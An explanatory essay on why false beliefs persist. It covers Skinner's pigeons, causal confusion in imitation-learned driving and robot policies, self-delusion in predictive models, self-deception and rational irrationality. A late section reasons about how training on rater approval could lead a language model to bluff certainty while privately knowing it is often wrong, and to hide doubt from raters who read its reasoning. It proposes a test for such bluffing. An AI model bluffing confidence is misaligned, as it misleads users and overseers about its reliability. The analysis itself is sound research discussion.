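The American psychologist B. F. Skinner, in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), described a way to produce superstitious behaviour in birds. He put a hungry pigeon in a cage for a few minutes each day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach at regular intervals, such as every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight pigeons developed rituals so distinct that two observers could agree on how often they occurred. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between meals, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage.

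Skinner thought that when food arrived, each bird became more likely to repeat whatever it happened to be doing, and so more likely to be doing it when food next came. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this as a positive feedback loop. One of Skinner's birds learned to hop from side to side. When he turned off the clock that controlled the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped, and it started hopping again when the food returned. While the clock was running, the food would have come just as often if the bird had stood still, but it seldom stood still long enough to learn this.

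In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated Skinner's procedure and recorded what the pigeons did in each second between meals. Soon after eating, the birds circled, flapped their wings or pecked at the floor. Later in the interval they nearly always pecked at the wall around the food opening, and kept pecking until the food came. The circling and flapping rarely coincided with food, so food can't have rewarded them in the way Skinner described.

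The pecking didn't fit Skinner's explanation either. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, so they were usually doing this when food arrived. If Skinner was right, they should have kept doing it. Instead they abruptly stopped and started pecking the wall. Pigeons naturally peck at food, so the birds seem to have been anticipating a meal rather than trying to bring one about.

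Some rituals don't fit Staddon and Simmelhag's explanation. Skinner's hopping bird kept hopping until the food came, and other laboratories had seen birds keep up habits other than pecking. But much of what looked like a false belief about causes was probably a correct expectation about time, combined with inborn behaviour. Pigeons can also judge causes quite well. Inside Science reports that in 1977 Peter Killeen had pigeons indicate whether a result was random or caused by their own actions, and they did about as well as people.

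### When a false alarm pays

A superstition can last because acting on it does little harm. In 2009 the biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko published a model that treats superstition as a bet. Inside Science illustrates it with a mouse that hears a rustle in the grass and bets that it is a cat. If the event a cue seems to signal follows it with probability *p*, responding in time brings a benefit *b*, and each response brings a loss *c*, the animal should respond whenever *pb* is greater than *c*.

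Suppose a mouse gains 100 by escaping a cat and loses 1 in feeding time whenever it runs. A cat causes 6 per cent of the rustles in the grass, so running from one gains 0.06 × 100 − 1 = 5 on average. A cat never causes the rustle of leaves overhead, so running from that always loses 1. If the two sounds are equally common and the mouse can't tell them apart, running from both gains 5 − 1 = 4 per pair, whereas ignoring both gains nothing. A mouse that learned the difference would gain 5, so learning is worth at most 1 per pair. If learning takes more effort than that, the mouse does better to keep fleeing from leaves for the rest of its life.

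The superstition stops paying if false cues become too common. With nine rustles in the leaves for every one in the grass, running from all ten earns 5 − 9 = −4, so the mouse should ignore them all, including the cat. In both cases the mouse may have the right idea of how dangerous rustles are on average. Its mistake is to treat two different sounds as one. (Unequal costs might also give an animal a biased belief about the danger, but this example doesn't need one.)

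### The brake light

Engineers often train robots and self-driving cars by *imitation learning*, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses two imaginary cars to show how this can go wrong. One car's policy receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both learn to match the recordings, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

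The extra information does harm because a policy can score well just by copying it. Suppose a camera records ten frames a second, and the human driver brakes for three seconds in every thirty. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A policy that copies the light is wrong in only two of the 300 frames, the first frame of braking and the first after it, so it is right 99.3 per cent of the time. A policy that watches for pedestrians but starts and ends each stop two frames late gets four frames wrong, so it scores lower even though it drives far more safely.

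Testing the policies on unseen recordings doesn't reveal the problem, because the same human driver made those recordings, and the light still comes on when the driver brakes. On the road, the policy chooses the actions itself, and it brakes only if the light is already on. Since the light comes on only when the car brakes, the car doesn't brake.

De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in work by Wang and others on driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy given the car's recent path predicted held-out recordings better than one without it, but drove worse. It averaged 6.5 collisions and 2.9 human interventions, compared with 3.4 and 1.3 for the other policy. De Haan's group also produced the fault deliberately in five simpler tasks, including the Atari game Pong, by adding the expert's previous action to the policy's input. In Pong, the action appeared as a small number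 in the corner of the screen. Adding it reduced the policy's error on held-out recordings but also lowered its score in the game.

Their remedy is to let the learner experiment. If each of *n* inputs may or may not cause the expert's action, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. The car example has two inputs, the pedestrian and the light, so there are four sets. During training, the program hides a random selection of inputs at each step, so a single network learns a different policy for every set. The program then drives with one set after another, records the total score each time, and uses linear regression to estimate how much each input adds to the score. It tries promising sets more often and finally chooses the best one. In another version, the program finds the situations where the policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do in them.

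Trying different sets of inputs revealed the true causes in two simple tasks, getting a car up a hill and controlling a hopping robot, and nearly undid the damage within tens of attempts. In Pong and one of the other two Atari games, this method did as well as a policy that had never been given the extra number. Asking the expert worked in the two simpler tasks but not in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that all of these tasks were artificial.

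They also tried to find the causes from the recordings alone, using a standard statistical test of whether an input still helps to predict the expert's action once the previous situation and action are known. In the hill task, the car's position and speed follow exactly from that earlier situation and action, so they add almost nothing to the prediction. The test therefore implied that they weren't causes, although the expert had used both.

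### The same fault in recent robots

Larger models and datasets have not removed the problem. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) reports that self-driving systems that do well on recordings often perform much worse when they control the car, and attributes this to causal confusion. The paper's own system outperformed competing systems on a difficult simulated driving test, with a success rate of about 49 per cent.

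*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) describes an extreme case, a drone that Lee trained on about 5.5 million frames of expert flight through simulated forests. On new expert frames, its typical error in speed was 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 missions. To find out why, Lee replaced one input at a time with the same input from another frame, and found that the drone was repeating its last command and making almost no use of the camera image. Replacing the last command typically changed the next one by 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the camera image or the destination changed it by 0.01.

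Lee then hid the last command from the drone, but it copied its measured speed instead. A method called DAgger helped more. The drone flew, a program with information about the forest that the drone lacked labelled each situation with the right action, and Lee trained the drone on the results. After one round of this training, the drone completed 21 per cent of 180 missions, but a second round lowered this to 13 per cent. Separate safety software, which remembered nearby obstacles and overrode dangerous commands, raised the first-round drone's success rate to 52 per cent but did not stop the policy from copying.

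Robots that take written instructions can learn to ignore them. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on a collection of more than a million robot recordings. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the way such collections are made. Each laboratory records a few tasks from a few camera positions, so a policy can identify the task from the camera view alone.

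They measure this with a number that is 1 if view and task determine each other and 0 if they are unrelated. For two laboratories that share neither views nor tasks, it equals

4 ÷ (*C* + 4),

where *C* adds up the variety of views and of tasks within each laboratory, in bits. If each laboratory has one view and one task, *C* is 0 and the number is 1. If each has four equally common views and four equally common tasks, combined freely, *C* is 8 and the number falls to a third. If the laboratories used all the same views, it would be 0.

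Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained robot policies on two tasks, each seen from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. A widely used policy called π0 attempted the task that matched the viewpoint in 99 per cent of the swapped trials and never completed the task it was instructed to do. The training recordings don't fully explain this, because a smaller policy trained on the same recordings never followed the viewpoint, though it completed only 10 per cent of the swapped trials.

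Gerigk and colleagues reduced the fault with a method called *task scrubbing*. During training, a second network predicts the task from the image, while the policy's image processing changes to make that prediction harder. This keeps changing the visual clue, so the instruction becomes a more reliable signal. After this training, π0 stopped following the viewpoint and completed 48 per cent of the swapped trials, with almost no loss on the original ones. In a test on a real robot, one policy had followed the background and cup colour in every swapped trial, but with the method it followed the instruction in every one. The method was less reliable with π0.5, a later version of π0, and failed in one of three training runs.

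Models that reason in words can also take such shortcuts. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained driving models to explain, before choosing an action, how an accident could have been avoided. One model mostly became more cautious: its success rate rose from 22 to 46 per cent in scenes where it should stop, but fell from 59 to 45 per cent in scenes where it should keep going. When Oh and Lee masked objects in the scene, the models changed their decisions about as often for irrelevant objects as for the ones that caused the accident, whereas people changed theirs only for the causes.

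### Taking one's own actions as evidence

A policy that copies its last command uses its own behaviour as a guide to what it should do next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows that a model can also use its own behaviour as evidence about the world. In the paper's simplest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. A model watches an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so the model correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

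Now the model has to choose for itself, with no information about where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice like the expert's, it assigns probability one to the prize being in box 1. Had it picked box 2, it would have done the same for box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. The remedy is to treat the action as an *intervention*, something the model did without any information about where the prize was. The probability that the chosen box holds the prize then stays at one half.

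Opening the box would correct this delusion, but in a longer game, failure can make the delusion stronger. Ortega and colleagues describe five slot machines, of which one pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert chooses the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Suppose a model that has learned these probabilities plays machine 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is one of the bad ones, so the model should divide the odds that machine 3 is best by 3. But it also treats its own choice as evidence, as if the expert had made it, which multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6, so overall the odds double after a loss.

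| Losses in a row on machine 3 | Probability that it is best, if the model counts its own choices as evidence | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

In one of Ortega and colleagues' simulations, the deluded model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best. The model responds to bad results, but it gives more weight to its own repeated choice of the machine.

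Language models learn from text by people who often know things that the text doesn't mention, so they could mistake their own words for evidence of such things. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then says cheeseburgers again when asked. They expect the problem to be small when the conversation provides plenty of information about the facts, and larger when it is ambiguous. If developers add the model's own text to its training data, the model will learn to repeat its false claims.

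A model can learn to discount its own actions if it practises acting. Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the model acts, the expert then reveals what they would have done, and the model learns from that answer while the game continues from the model's move. No number of expert recordings can replace this, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the model's mistakes. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) reports that a model playing a padlock game had fewer delusions after further training on its own games. Reinforcement learning should also help, because it too trains a model on the results of its own choices.

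### Seeing causes in a table of patients

Language models can also infer a cause from data that don't support one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three models 1,000 lists of patients in which recovery was equally common with and without a treatment. For example, 20 of 50 patients who took a pill might recover, along with 20 of 50 who didn't. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (no effect) to 100 (total effectiveness). The average rating was 76 for GPT-4o-Mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini answered 0 about 20% of the time, Claude about 5%, and GPT-4o-Mini never.

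The models' knowledge of real drugs can't explain the results. A sensible judge would not conclude from one short list that paracetamol does nothing for fever, but the models rated invented medicines at least as highly as real ones. A better explanation is that models may avoid the ends of a scale, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. They had no human subjects for comparison and did not prompt the models to reason step by step. All three models date from 2024. A current agent could calculate the two recovery rates before answering, so the study is weak evidence about what such an agent would conclude.

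### False belief, bad habit or wrong goal

The car that brakes for its brake light may falsely believe that the light signals danger. It may instead have no belief about the light and repeat its last action out of habit, or it may have learned the goal of matching its braking to the light. All three would produce the same recordings but should lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

A belief can affect many actions and expectations. If the car believed the light meant danger, it should also sound its horn when the light came on and expect to find someone in the road, whereas a habit would affect only the braking. A car whose goal was to match its braking to the light would look for another way to do so if its brakes failed, perhaps by switching off the light. One could test Skinner's hopping pigeon by feeding it until it was full. If it hopped because it expected hopping to bring food, it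 should then stop, but a habit might continue for a while.

By these standards, Lee's drone seems to have a bad habit rather than a false belief. Its last command affects its next one, but nothing suggests that it uses the last command to estimate where the trees are. Ortega and colleagues' model has something much closer to a false belief, since it assigns each machine a probability of being the best and uses these probabilities both to predict rewards and to choose a machine.

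π0 is harder to classify. When the viewpoint and the instruction conflict, it goes after the wrong object, much as a robot with the wrong goal would. It might instead have a false belief about what it has been asked to do. One could check by asking a similar robot to name its task as it worked. If it named the right task while doing the wrong one, a false belief about the instruction would not be the explanation. Gerigk and colleagues looked inside several policies and found that the image pulls the planned action towards the wrong task in the early stages of processing. In some policies the instruction pulls it back later, but in others this correction is weak. Perhaps π0 has neither a settled belief nor a settled goal, only two influences on its actions, of which the image is the stronger.

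### Separating the cue from the cause

A learner has no basis for preferring the cause to the cue unless it encounters cases where they differ. In the braking example, copying the light gives the wrong action in only two of 300 frames. Once the car drives itself, the cue and the cause differ every time a pedestrian steps into the road, but the car must still learn from what happens next, which it can do if its developers continue to train it on its own driving.

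Developers can also separate real causes from coincidental cues by changing the recordings a robot learns from. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that learned to pull a book from a shelf either sideways or upwards, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the recordings, sideways pulls usually had a white background, so the robot could rely on the colour instead. A program identified these recordings as the source of the failures, and rebalancing the data raised the success rate to 84 per cent. Another program wrongly attributed the failures to the book on top.

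Task scrubbing is only an apparent exception, because the developers' tests replaced the robots' own practice in cases where the cue was separated from the cause. The robots never practised with the viewpoints swapped, but Gerigk and colleagues used swapped trials to decide how strongly to scrub each policy. They also had to tell the second network which task each recording showed.

A learner may keep a false belief even after acting in situations that expose it. Lee's drone flew in thousands of situations where repeating its last command was a mistake, and it learned the right action for each. It still repeated its last command when Lee tested it on the expert's recordings.

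## Self-serving beliefs that pay because they are false

Lee's drone failed its missions because it repeated its last command, so its training at least discouraged the fault. But experience reinforces some false beliefs, because people do better with them than they would with the truth.

A saleswoman might make a sale on 30 per cent of her calls if she knows that this is her rate, but on 35 per cent if she thinks her rate is 50 per cent, because she sounds surer of herself. After 100 calls, she has made 35 sales instead of the 50 she expected, but she has earned more than she would have with an accurate belief. Whether she corrects the mistake depends on whether she learns more from the failed prediction or from the extra money.

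Her belief is self-serving, so it is an exception to the premise that false beliefs cause failures. A belief with no practical consequences for the person who holds it, such as a comforting opinion about distant politics, is different. A false belief that helps only by luck doesn't count either. A traveller who gets the departure time wrong and misses a plane that crashes has gained from a false belief, but the same mistake won't help next time.

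### A test for useful false beliefs

In *The evolution of misbelief* (2010), the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett looked for false beliefs that natural selection has favoured, and set three conditions. The belief must have regularly helped our ancestors. It must be a real belief, not just a cautious way of acting. And the benefit must come from the false belief itself, not only from the system that produces it.

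They explain the third condition with smoke detectors. A detector that gives false alarms is better than one that misses fires, but nobody gains from a false alarm. Likewise, hopeful people may succeed more often because they try more things, but their unfulfilled hopes do them no good.

Most beliefs proposed as useful because they are false don't qualify. Sham medicines help some patients recover, and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggests that this is because the body saves its most demanding defences until help seems to have arrived. If so, people evolved to respond to signs of help that were usually genuine, and a sugar pill just triggers that response. Belief in watchful gods might have kept people honest, but McKay and Dennett found the evidence weak. In one experiment, students cheated less after hearing that someone had seen a ghost in the room, but the researchers hadn't recorded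 which students believed in ghosts.

McKay and Dennett accept only *positive illusions* as beliefs that help people because they are false. These are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself, one's future or the people one loves. In one study they cite, 95 per cent of people rated their partner more favourably than the average partner. In another, 86 per cent of parents thought their child had more good qualities than the average child. Such beliefs may keep couples together and make parents more attentive.

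Strictly speaking, these beliefs are useful because the truth would be discouraging, not because they are false. A father who thinks his daughter is gifted will be just as attentive if he is right. If she is ordinary, knowing that would discourage him.

McKay and Dennett cite a study of men who had been living with AIDS for about a year in the late 1980s, when the disease was usually fatal. Those who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than those who scored low. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, symptoms and the men's own reports of their health. But the study was observational, and some men may have accepted death because they sensed a decline that the questionnaires missed. In that case, the illness would explain both their acceptance and their earlier deaths.

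In *Our Evolving Beliefs About Evolved Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett tried to answer several other doubts that critics had raised. Some critics noted that if nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten, the average is one accident each, so nine of the ten really are better than average. McKay and Dennett replied that people also overrate themselves on traits without such a lopsided distribution. Others pointed out that positive illusions are better documented in Western societies than elsewhere. McKay and Dennett accepted that the evidence was mixed, but suggested that cultures might evolve useful illusions of their own.

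The philosopher Owen Flanagan objected that a tennis player need only believe that winning is possible, which may well be true. McKay and Dennett answered that good players often believe they will win, and when both players in a match believe this, one of them is wrong. The psychologist David Dunning argued that some illusions last only because people never get the evidence against them. For example, someone who thinks strangers are untrustworthy avoids relying on them and so never learns whether they can be trusted. Such a belief would last because the person never tries the alternative, rather than because the belief benefits them. McKay and Dennett conceded that researchers still had to show that illusions reliably occur where they would be useful.

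### When one mistake costs more than the other

A broader theory, *error management theory*, starts from the fact that some mistakes are much worse than others. In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) argue that if one kind of error regularly did our ancestors more harm than its opposite, selection should have favoured a bias towards the less harmful one. They use this to explain biases as different as misjudging when an approaching object will arrive and being too optimistic about the future.

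A forager, like the mouse that runs from rustling leaves, may do best to act on a small chance of danger. Suppose the forager loses 1 unit by refusing good berries and 99 by eating poisonous ones. If the probability of poison is *p*, the average loss is 1 − *p* from refusing and 99*p* from eating, so the forager should refuse whenever *p* is above 1 per cent. If the berries are 5 per cent likely to be poisonous, the forager should leave them alone, even though they are very likely safe.

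McKay and Dennett object that this calls for cautious action, not a false belief. People look both ways before crossing a road they are nearly sure is empty, because they think a car might be coming and looking takes little effort.

A false belief could produce the same caution. A second forager might refuse only berries that seem more likely than not to be poisonous, but always overestimate the odds of poison by a factor of 99. A 5 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 19. This forager takes them to be 99 to 19, a probability of about 84 per cent, and also refuses. The two foragers will always refuse the same berries.

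The two foragers behave differently once they want berries for another purpose. Suppose smearing the juice on an arrow takes 1 unit of effort and brings a benefit of 5 if the juice is poisonous. The accurate forager expects a benefit of 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 and doesn't bother. The other expects 0.84 × 5 = 4.2, and wastes the effort 19 times out of 20. Unlike an exaggerated belief, which suits only the purpose that shaped it, an accurate belief can serve both purposes with a different threshold for each.

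Martie Haselton and David Buss replied to McKay and Dennett that even if evolution could have produced caution without false beliefs, this doesn't show that it did. Selection has to work with the brains that exist. McKay and Efferson similarly argue that biased beliefs can be an advantage only if something limits a creature's ability to form accurate ones. An agent that can estimate probabilities well and set its own thresholds doesn't need the bias.

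Haselton and Buss also suggested that a man who overestimates a woman's interest in him may gain confidence that she finds attractive. McKay and Dennett thought this more promising than Haselton and Buss's other suggestions. The forager's belief doesn't affect whether the berries are poisonous, but other people may react to what someone believes.

### Deceiving oneself to persuade others

Liars can give themselves away by fidgeting or hesitating, but a person who sincerely believes a boast has nothing to conceal. In his theory of self-deception, the biologist Robert Trivers argued that animals that live by deceiving others and detecting deceit should therefore evolve to hide some of the truth from themselves.

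An obvious difficulty with the theory is that someone who lies about where the food is, and believes the lie, will go hungry too. McKay and Dennett also knew of no direct evidence for the theory when they wrote. In a preliminary study by McKay and others, people who scored high on a measure of self-deception seemed, if anything, less trustworthy to people who had just met them.

Direct evidence comes from Schwardmann and van der Weele's *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). They gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test and placed them in anonymous groups of four. They then told half the participants, the contestants, that they could earn €15 by persuading others in short interviews that they had done well on the test. Before the interviews, all participants privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, and could win €3 under rules that made an honest estimate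 the best choice.

Half the people in any group of four are in the top two, so accurate estimates would have averaged 50 per cent. People who knew nothing about the interviews averaged 57.8 per cent, and the contestants averaged 62.0. This difference was only just statistically significant and depended on one very pessimistic person in the first group. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, with averages of 54.4 and 60.8 per cent.

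The researchers also tested whether confidence persuaded employers. They gave each contestant a hint about their result that was right three times out of four, so people who had done equally well could end up more or less confident by chance. Each contestant then met four "employers" and told each one, in a single sentence, how likely they were to be in the top two. Every extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employers' estimates by about 0.32 points. At that rate, the contestants' additional overconfidence of 4 to 6 points would have raised an employer's estimate by only one or two points.

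The experiment also gave contestants unusually little reason to care about the truth. They could win five times as much by persuading someone as by estimating accurately, and they faced no later decisions that overconfidence might harm. In some sessions, the employers first had a three-minute lesson in spotting lies. Those employers seemed to respond to contestants' real performance rather than their confidence, but too few contestants in those sessions received a misleading hint to be sure.

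Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in another experiment. Participants who expected that they would have to persuade others sought feedback on their performance in ways likely to bring good news, which may help explain the pattern.

Persuasion can't be the whole explanation for such habits. *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, a post on an online forum, gives the example of someone playing a computer game at ten in the evening who has nobody else to convince but still decides that going to bed half an hour late won't matter. The post suggests that a short-sighted part of the mind is tricking a newer part that plans ahead, and that this has never been useful. A reply offers a simpler explanation, that the brain looks for thoughts that feel good and sometimes finds them by avoiding unpleasant ones. On either account, the false belief is rewarding at the time but may still be bad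 for the person who holds it.

### Managers who misremember their results

A useful false belief is hard to keep if its holder keeps seeing the evidence against it. McKay and Dennett imagine an alarm clock that secretly sets itself ten minutes fast at night. It would get its owner out of bed in good time only until the owner worked out that it was fast. Similarly, people who overrate themselves at work would probably stop doing so if they received regular, detailed reports of their performance.

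Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied roughly 230 managers who each ran one store in a food and drink chain. Every quarter the company ranked the managers, sent them the full table and paid bonuses according to rank. The median bonus was about 22 per cent of basic pay. In late 2015, the researchers asked managers to predict which fifth of the table they would finish in, and offered about $22 for a correct answer.

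Predictions can turn out too high through bad luck, so the researchers compared them with a statistical model's forecasts from each manager's last eight results. Of the 77 managers in this comparison, 48 per cent made predictions more optimistic than the model's, and 21 per cent made less optimistic ones. Overconfidence was about as common among managers with long experience as among newer ones.

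Memory offers part of the explanation. The researchers asked managers to recall their rank in a table they had received about two months before, and paid them if their answer was within ten places of the correct one. Managers who had finished near the top remembered accurately, but overall 56 per cent remembered a better rank than they had achieved, and 24 per cent a worse one. Those who remembered too good a rank were also about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident about the future. These managers had seen their results and even discussed them with a superior, but many then forgot the part that would have corrected their beliefs.

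It is less clear that overconfidence helped the managers. Huffman and colleagues found that overconfident managers performed no worse than the rest, though they hired fewer assistant managers and gave their staff less freedom in an experiment on delegation. Confidence may have made them work harder, which made up for some bad decisions. Or the belief may have had little effect on their sales and made them feel better. The study is good evidence that a false belief can survive frequent feedback, but weaker evidence that the belief helped the people who held it.

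### A spell against bullets

*Why being wrong can be right* (Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra, 2017) describes a false belief that could get people killed. Until 2012, militias regularly raided the village of Bulambika, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. That year an elder dreamed that his ancestors had taught him to make young men bulletproof. He tested the spell on a goat, which survived when he shot at it.

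Young men who had fled from raids now went through the ritual and fought, at first with machetes. Some died. But the spell came with conditions, such as not drinking rainwater or eating courgettes, and the villagers concluded that the dead had probably broken one. The survivors captured guns, and by 2015 the village was at peace.

Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra argue that the belief harmed individuals but helped the village. In a simplified version of their model, ten young men each choose whether to fight. Each man who fights makes all ten better off by 3, but the danger makes him worse off by 10. A man who understands the danger won't fight, because he would lose 10 to gain 3. If all ten understand it, nobody fights and they all get 0. If the spell convinces them that they would lose only 2, they all fight, and each really gets 10 × 3 − 10 = 20. But a secret sceptic who ran away while the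 other nine fought would get 9 × 3 = 27.

Experience within the village therefore favours the sceptic, and the belief should die out unless something else sustains it. Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra suggest that villages with the belief survive more often, and that other villages copy them. This is more likely where villages are small, people rarely move between them and fighting is frequent, as in eastern Congo.

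Their evidence comes from interviews and focus groups, including the story of a village that won. Villages whose young men charged at gunmen with machetes and lost are less likely to have survived to be interviewed. The belief might also have lasted without helping anyone. In *The cultural evolution of epistemic practices*, Hong and Henrich (2021) found that people can overrate divination, the use of rituals to discover hidden facts, because they start with strong faith in it and because failures go unreported. The villagers' excuses for their dead could have protected belief in the spell in much the same way.

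### Wishful thinking in language models

Some benefits that people get from false beliefs, such as the help optimism gives the immune system, depend on having a human body, which a language model lacks. But a model learns from text written by hopeful and boastful people, and its developers may then reward it for pleasing others.

Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025), in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, tested language models for wishful thinking. In one scenario, they told four models that simulations gave a team a 50 per cent chance of winning, then asked how likely the team was to win. In some versions, the model played a character who badly wanted a particular result. The other scenarios involved hurricanes, balls drawn from an urn and quidditch, the sport in the Harry Potter books.

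Without a character to play, the models kept to 50 per cent. Two showed clear wishful thinking when they played sports fans. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave 66.5 per cent on average for a very welcome football result and 40 per cent for a very unwelcome one. DeepSeek V3 gave 62.5 and 33 per cent for the equivalent quidditch results. No model showed wishful thinking about the urn, where they tended to calculate.

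In a second experiment, the researchers tested ten models on the urn and told them to consider human biases. When they added that the character felt hopeful, three models gave higher probabilities for welcome results and lower ones for unwelcome results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, averaged 61.5 per cent for welcome results and 38.5 per cent for unwelcome ones. Some models also raised their estimates when the character had nothing to gain, and wrote about feeling optimistic.

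This looks much more like imitation than self-deception. The bias appeared when the instructions called for a biased human, and mostly in sport, where the training data probably includes a great deal of writing by partisan fans. All ten models date from early 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently. More importantly, the models had no stake in the results. An agent that forecasts whether it will finish a programming job is more like the saleswoman, because a confident forecast may win it the work. Yongsatianchot and Marsella suggest studying whether models overestimate their own accuracy or underestimate how hard a task is.

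### Whether approval teaches belief or bluff

Training on human approval could certainly reward overconfident statements. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time on some kind of question. Raters give 1 point to a confident answer unless they notice that it is wrong, when they give 0. They give 0.7 to any answer that admits doubt. If they notice a share *d* of the errors, a confident answer earns

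1 − 0.4*d*

on average. This is more than 0.7 whenever *d* is below 0.75. Raters who miss more than a quarter of the mistakes will therefore teach the model to sound certain, although it is wrong four times in ten. Raters who catch every mistake will teach it to admit doubt.

Such a model's answers need not reflect its beliefs. Trivers's theory depends on liars giving themselves away, but a rater who sees only a model's answer has no facial cues to go on, so bluffing earns the same approval as sincere overconfidence. The model could keep an accurate estimate that it is 60 per cent likely to be right and use it to decide when to check its work, while still giving the user an answer that expresses certainty.

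The balance could change if raters also read the model's reasoning and marked an answer down whenever the reasoning was less confident than the answer. Doubts in the reasoning would then give away a bluff, as fidgeting can give away a liar, and training would favour reasoning without them. If the model relied on that reasoning to decide what to check, it would start to make the same mistakes as a truly overconfident person. This would come close to Trivers's mechanism, with training in place of natural selection.

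A version of the Munich experiment could help show whether a model that overstates its abilities is bluffing or believes what it says. Researchers could ask the model to forecast its success on a set of tasks, once when a high forecast would help it win the work and once when only accuracy is rewarded. They could also let it give up some reward for a second attempt before it submits each answer. A bluffing model would inflate only the forecast meant to win work, and would still take second attempts at the tasks it was likely to fail. A model that had come to believe its inflated forecasts would skip too many of those second attempts.

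Running the same test before and after training on approval would show where the habit came from. Kalai and colleagues note that reinforcement learning may disturb a model's calibration, which gives some reason to suspect the training on approval. But the habit could also come from the text the model learned from. If programmers usually promise to finish sooner than they do, a model that accurately predicts what programmers write will produce the same promises.

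## Believing what is pleasant or loyal when error costs nothing

A programmer who promises too hopefully to finish by Friday discovers the mistake on Friday. But someone who votes for a tariff because they believe it will make the country richer may never discover that they were wrong. One vote almost never decides an election, so their life will go the same way whether they were right or not. Unlike the overconfident saleswoman, they don't earn money from the mistake, but they may enjoy the belief or have friends who share it, and they lose nothing by keeping it.

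The economist Bryan Caplan uses the term *rational irrationality* for people's tendency to relax their standards of evidence where being wrong does them little harm. Caplan (2001), in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, contrasted this with the older theory of rational ignorance, which holds that voters don't study policy because one vote is so unlikely to matter. If voters only lacked information, they should be unsure of themselves and their mistakes should point in all directions. In Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), Caplan argues that they are instead confident, get angry when someone contradicts them, and tend to make the same mistakes. In one survey, 41 per cent of Americans thought that foreign aid was one of the two largest parts of the federal budget. Only 14 per cent thought that Social Security was, though it was far larger.

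### The price of a false belief

Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the book that followed the essay, treats irrationality as something people buy. A nationalist enjoys thinking that foreign goods are junk, and a surgeon may take pride in thinking they operate well when drunk. Caplan defines the price of such a belief as what its holder can expect to lose by acting on it. The nationalist, for example, overpays for inferior goods, and the surgeon loses a career.

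For a voter, let *D* be the most they would pay to have the better of two policies instead of the worse, and *p* the probability that their vote decides which one wins. The price of a false belief about the policies is *p* × *D*. Suppose the better policy is worth $1,000 to a voter who has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election. The price is then

$1,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = $0.0001,

or a hundredth of a cent. If the false belief gives them even a cent's worth of comfort, they come out ahead. A buyer who overvalued a used car by $1,000 could lose the whole sum.

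A wrong vote costs the country much more than it costs the voter. If the worse policy costs each of 100 million people $1,000, a wrong vote does an average of $10,000 of harm. Caplan compares this to air pollution, where each driver barely notices their own exhaust but breathes everyone else's.

That figure ought to trouble a voter who cares about other people, and Caplan accepts that voters generally support what they think is best for society. But *D* measures only what a voter would personally give up to get the better policy, so even someone who would pay $10,000 for it faces a price of only a tenth of a cent for being wrong.

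Caplan draws a demand curve for irrationality, with the price on the vertical axis and, on the horizontal axis, how far someone's belief departs from the one an unbiased person would hold. The curve slopes down to the right because people stray further from the truth when the price is lower. When the price is zero, they believe whatever feels best. For someone who never wants to be irrational, the curve is a vertical line at zero. Caplan is especially interested in people whose curve stays very close to that line until the price is almost zero, then runs far out to the right. They would seem sensible as shoppers but very irrational as voters.

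### Rationality on standby

Caplan suggests that people believe what they like by default but keep their rationality on "standby". They watch for questions where a mistake would seriously harm them, and think harder when they meet one. They may be no more aware of doing this than a driver is of the steps in starting a car. On this account, people don't need to work out the truth and weigh it against their comfort before rejecting it.

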